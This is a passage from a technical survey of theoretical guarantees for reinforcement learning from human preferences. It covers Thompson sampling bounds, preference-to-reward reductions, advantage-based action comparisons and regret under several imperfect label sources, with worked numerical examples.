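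For nonlinear classes, Wu and Sun use Thompson sampling, which draws a reward function and a transition model from the posterior and plays the best policy for them. Only the reward part of the regret bound has a factor of κ. However, the bound holds on average over problems drawn from a known prior, so it does not rule out high regret on a particular problem.

Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, sample action values instead, which estimate the total future reward after each action. They bound the regret, again averaged over a prior, by order

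κH · √(d_BE · T · log N),

where d_BE, the Bellman eluder dimension, measures how long a learner can keep making new errors in its action values. They state that κ is 2 for the logistic function. Its inverse slope is never below 4, though, and under their assumptions it reaches about e^H, so this bound is exponential in H as well.

Two other assumptions limit the result. The algorithm needs the transition probabilities to turn action values into trajectory rewards, and the main analysis assumes they are known. Feng and Fu suggest estimating them from counts, with an error of order 1/√t after t episodes, but the error can shrink at that rate everywhere only if the learner keeps trying every action in every state. The theorem also enlarges the function class to include every posterior that might arise. Feng and Fu acknowledge that, even for a finite class, this can make log N proportional to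 T, in which case the bound grows linearly in T.

### Turning preferences into rewards

Wang and colleagues proposed a different approach in 2023, a reduction that converts the labels into numerical rewards and passes them to an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. According to Wu and Sun, the learner compares its current policy with a fixed comparator, and the amount of computation depends on the algorithm that receives the rewards. The guarantee covers the quality of the final policy, not regret during learning.

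The slope of σ determines how many labels such a conversion takes. If a trajectory beats the comparator with probability p, its reward exceeds the comparator's by log(p/(1 − p)), the inverse of σ. After m comparisons, the estimate of p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m). Inverting σ divides this error by the slope, which is also p(1 − p), so the standard error of the reward is

1/√(m · σ'(gap)).

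When the gap is at its largest, the learner therefore needs about κ/ε² labels to estimate it with a standard error of ε. For a gap of 10 and a standard error of 0.5, that is about 88,000 labels for one trajectory. An analysis that assumes the largest label noise and the smallest slope at the same time gives order κ²/ε² instead.

The learner needs far fewer labels if it chooses its comparators better. Suppose it has stored nine other trajectories whose rewards divide the gap into ten steps of 1. It can then measure each step separately and add up the results. About 200 labels per step, or 2,000 in total, give the same standard error of 0.5. The exponential number of labels therefore comes from using a single fixed comparator, as it did for XPO. Finding the intermediate trajectories also takes labels, but a learner that improves gradually will produce many of them anyway.

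### Comparing single actions

*Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) first studies a learner that collects all its trajectories before asking for labels. The learner runs the pairs of policies whose features differ most in poorly covered directions, sends all the resulting pairs of trajectories to labellers at once, and plans with the fitted rewards. For linear rewards, the number of labels is of order κ²d²/ε², times powers of H and of the bounds on features and weights.

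The number of states doesn't enter, because learning the transitions takes trajectories but no labels. Zhan and colleagues compare this with LPbRL, which needs a label for every pair it runs. On the other hand, a learner that chooses its pairs without any knowledge of the rewards cannot favour close comparisons, so this design leaves κ² in place. (Their formula for κ contains e^(2R), but rewards between 0 and R give e^R.)

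They avoid the dependence on the largest trajectory reward by comparing two actions in the same state. The number of labels then scales with a bound on the advantage function of the optimal policy. The advantage of an action is the change in expected total reward from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards, rather than acting optimally throughout. It is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones.

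Advantages can be small even when trajectory rewards vary enormously. In a task with 100 steps, a policy that always acts badly may lose 100, while a single bad action may reduce the reward by only 2 if the learner can recover from it. The slope factor is then 9.5 for comparing actions and about 10^43 for comparing trajectories. A policy's total shortfall is exactly the expected sum of the advantages it gives up along its own trajectories, so if each action gives up at most 0.01, the policy loses at most 1 over 100 steps. The benefit disappears if one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, as when a robot falls off a ledge early on.

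Comparing two actions by their advantages is also harder for the labeller than comparing two trajectories. The labeller has to judge what would happen later under optimal play, which they may never have seen, instead of only what happened. A chess beginner can tell which of two finished games went better but often can't tell which of two moves is stronger. If labellers instead imagine how they or the current policy would continue, their labels measure a different quantity and may favour an action that is worse under optimal play.

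### Several imperfect sources

All the bounds so far assume that labels follow the preference model exactly. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* relaxes this assumption. In each episode, M sources, such as different annotators or reward models, label the same pair of trajectories, one from the learner's policy and one from a fixed reference policy. Over all T episodes, the gaps between each source's preference probabilities and the ideal ones may total at most ω, the deviation budget. For example, a source that is off by one percentage point in each of 10,000 episodes has a total deviation of 100. Regret is the loss in ideal win probability against the reference policy.

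No algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(T/M) or below the order of ω. The first limit comes from label noise, which M independent labels reduce. To prove the second, suppose that one of two actions is truly better by ω/T in win probability and that every source answers by tossing a coin. The sources deviate from the ideal only when the learner plays the better action, and then by ω/T, so they stay within the budget. The learner cannot tell from the labels which action is better, so in at least one of the two cases it chooses the worse action at least half the time and loses at least ω/2 in total.

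Therefore, if every label is off by a fixed amount, ω and the unavoidable regret both grow in proportion to T, however many sources there are.

Ignoring the deviations can lead to regret much higher than this minimum. An optimistic learner that pools all labels and treats them as unbiased can have regret of order ω√T, up to the maximum of T. This step of the proof comes from work on corrupted linear bandits. With 10,000 episodes, one source and ω = 100, both lower limits are about 100, whereas ω√T is 10,000, the largest possible regret.

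The paper's algorithm, RL-MSIP, gives less weight to a label when the plausible reward functions still disagree strongly about that comparison, since a biased label does the most damage there. If the transitions are known and rewards are linear in d features, its regret is of order d√(T/M) + dω. The deviations now add to the regret instead of multiplying √T. With unknown transitions that are linear in d' features, the bound becomes

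d√(T/M) + ω(d + Hd') + H · d'^(3/2) · √T.

The abstract gives the rate as √(T/M) + ω, which omits the bound's last term. That term does not shrink with M, because extra sources label the same trajectories and add no information about the environment. For d = d' = 10 and H = 10, it is over 30 times the label term even with one source, so collecting more labels per episode would barely improve the bound.

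The algorithm also needs an upper bound on ω in advance. If the guess is too low, the guarantee fails entirely. A guess of √(T/M) does not worsen the regret bound's order of magnitude when the true budget is smaller.

These bounds do not contain κ, but the version for general function classes includes the same kind of eluder dimension as PbOP's bound. For Bradley–Terry preferences with R = 10, the estimate in Chen and colleagues' 2022 paper allows that dimension to reach about 30 million times d. The dimension multiplies both ω and the label noise.

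A small budget in win probability can also allow a large error in reward. If the reference policy is poor, the best trajectory may beat the reference trajectory 99.995% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 10. If a source's labels favour the best trajectory only 99% of the time, they deviate by less than one percentage point but imply a reward gap of 4.6.
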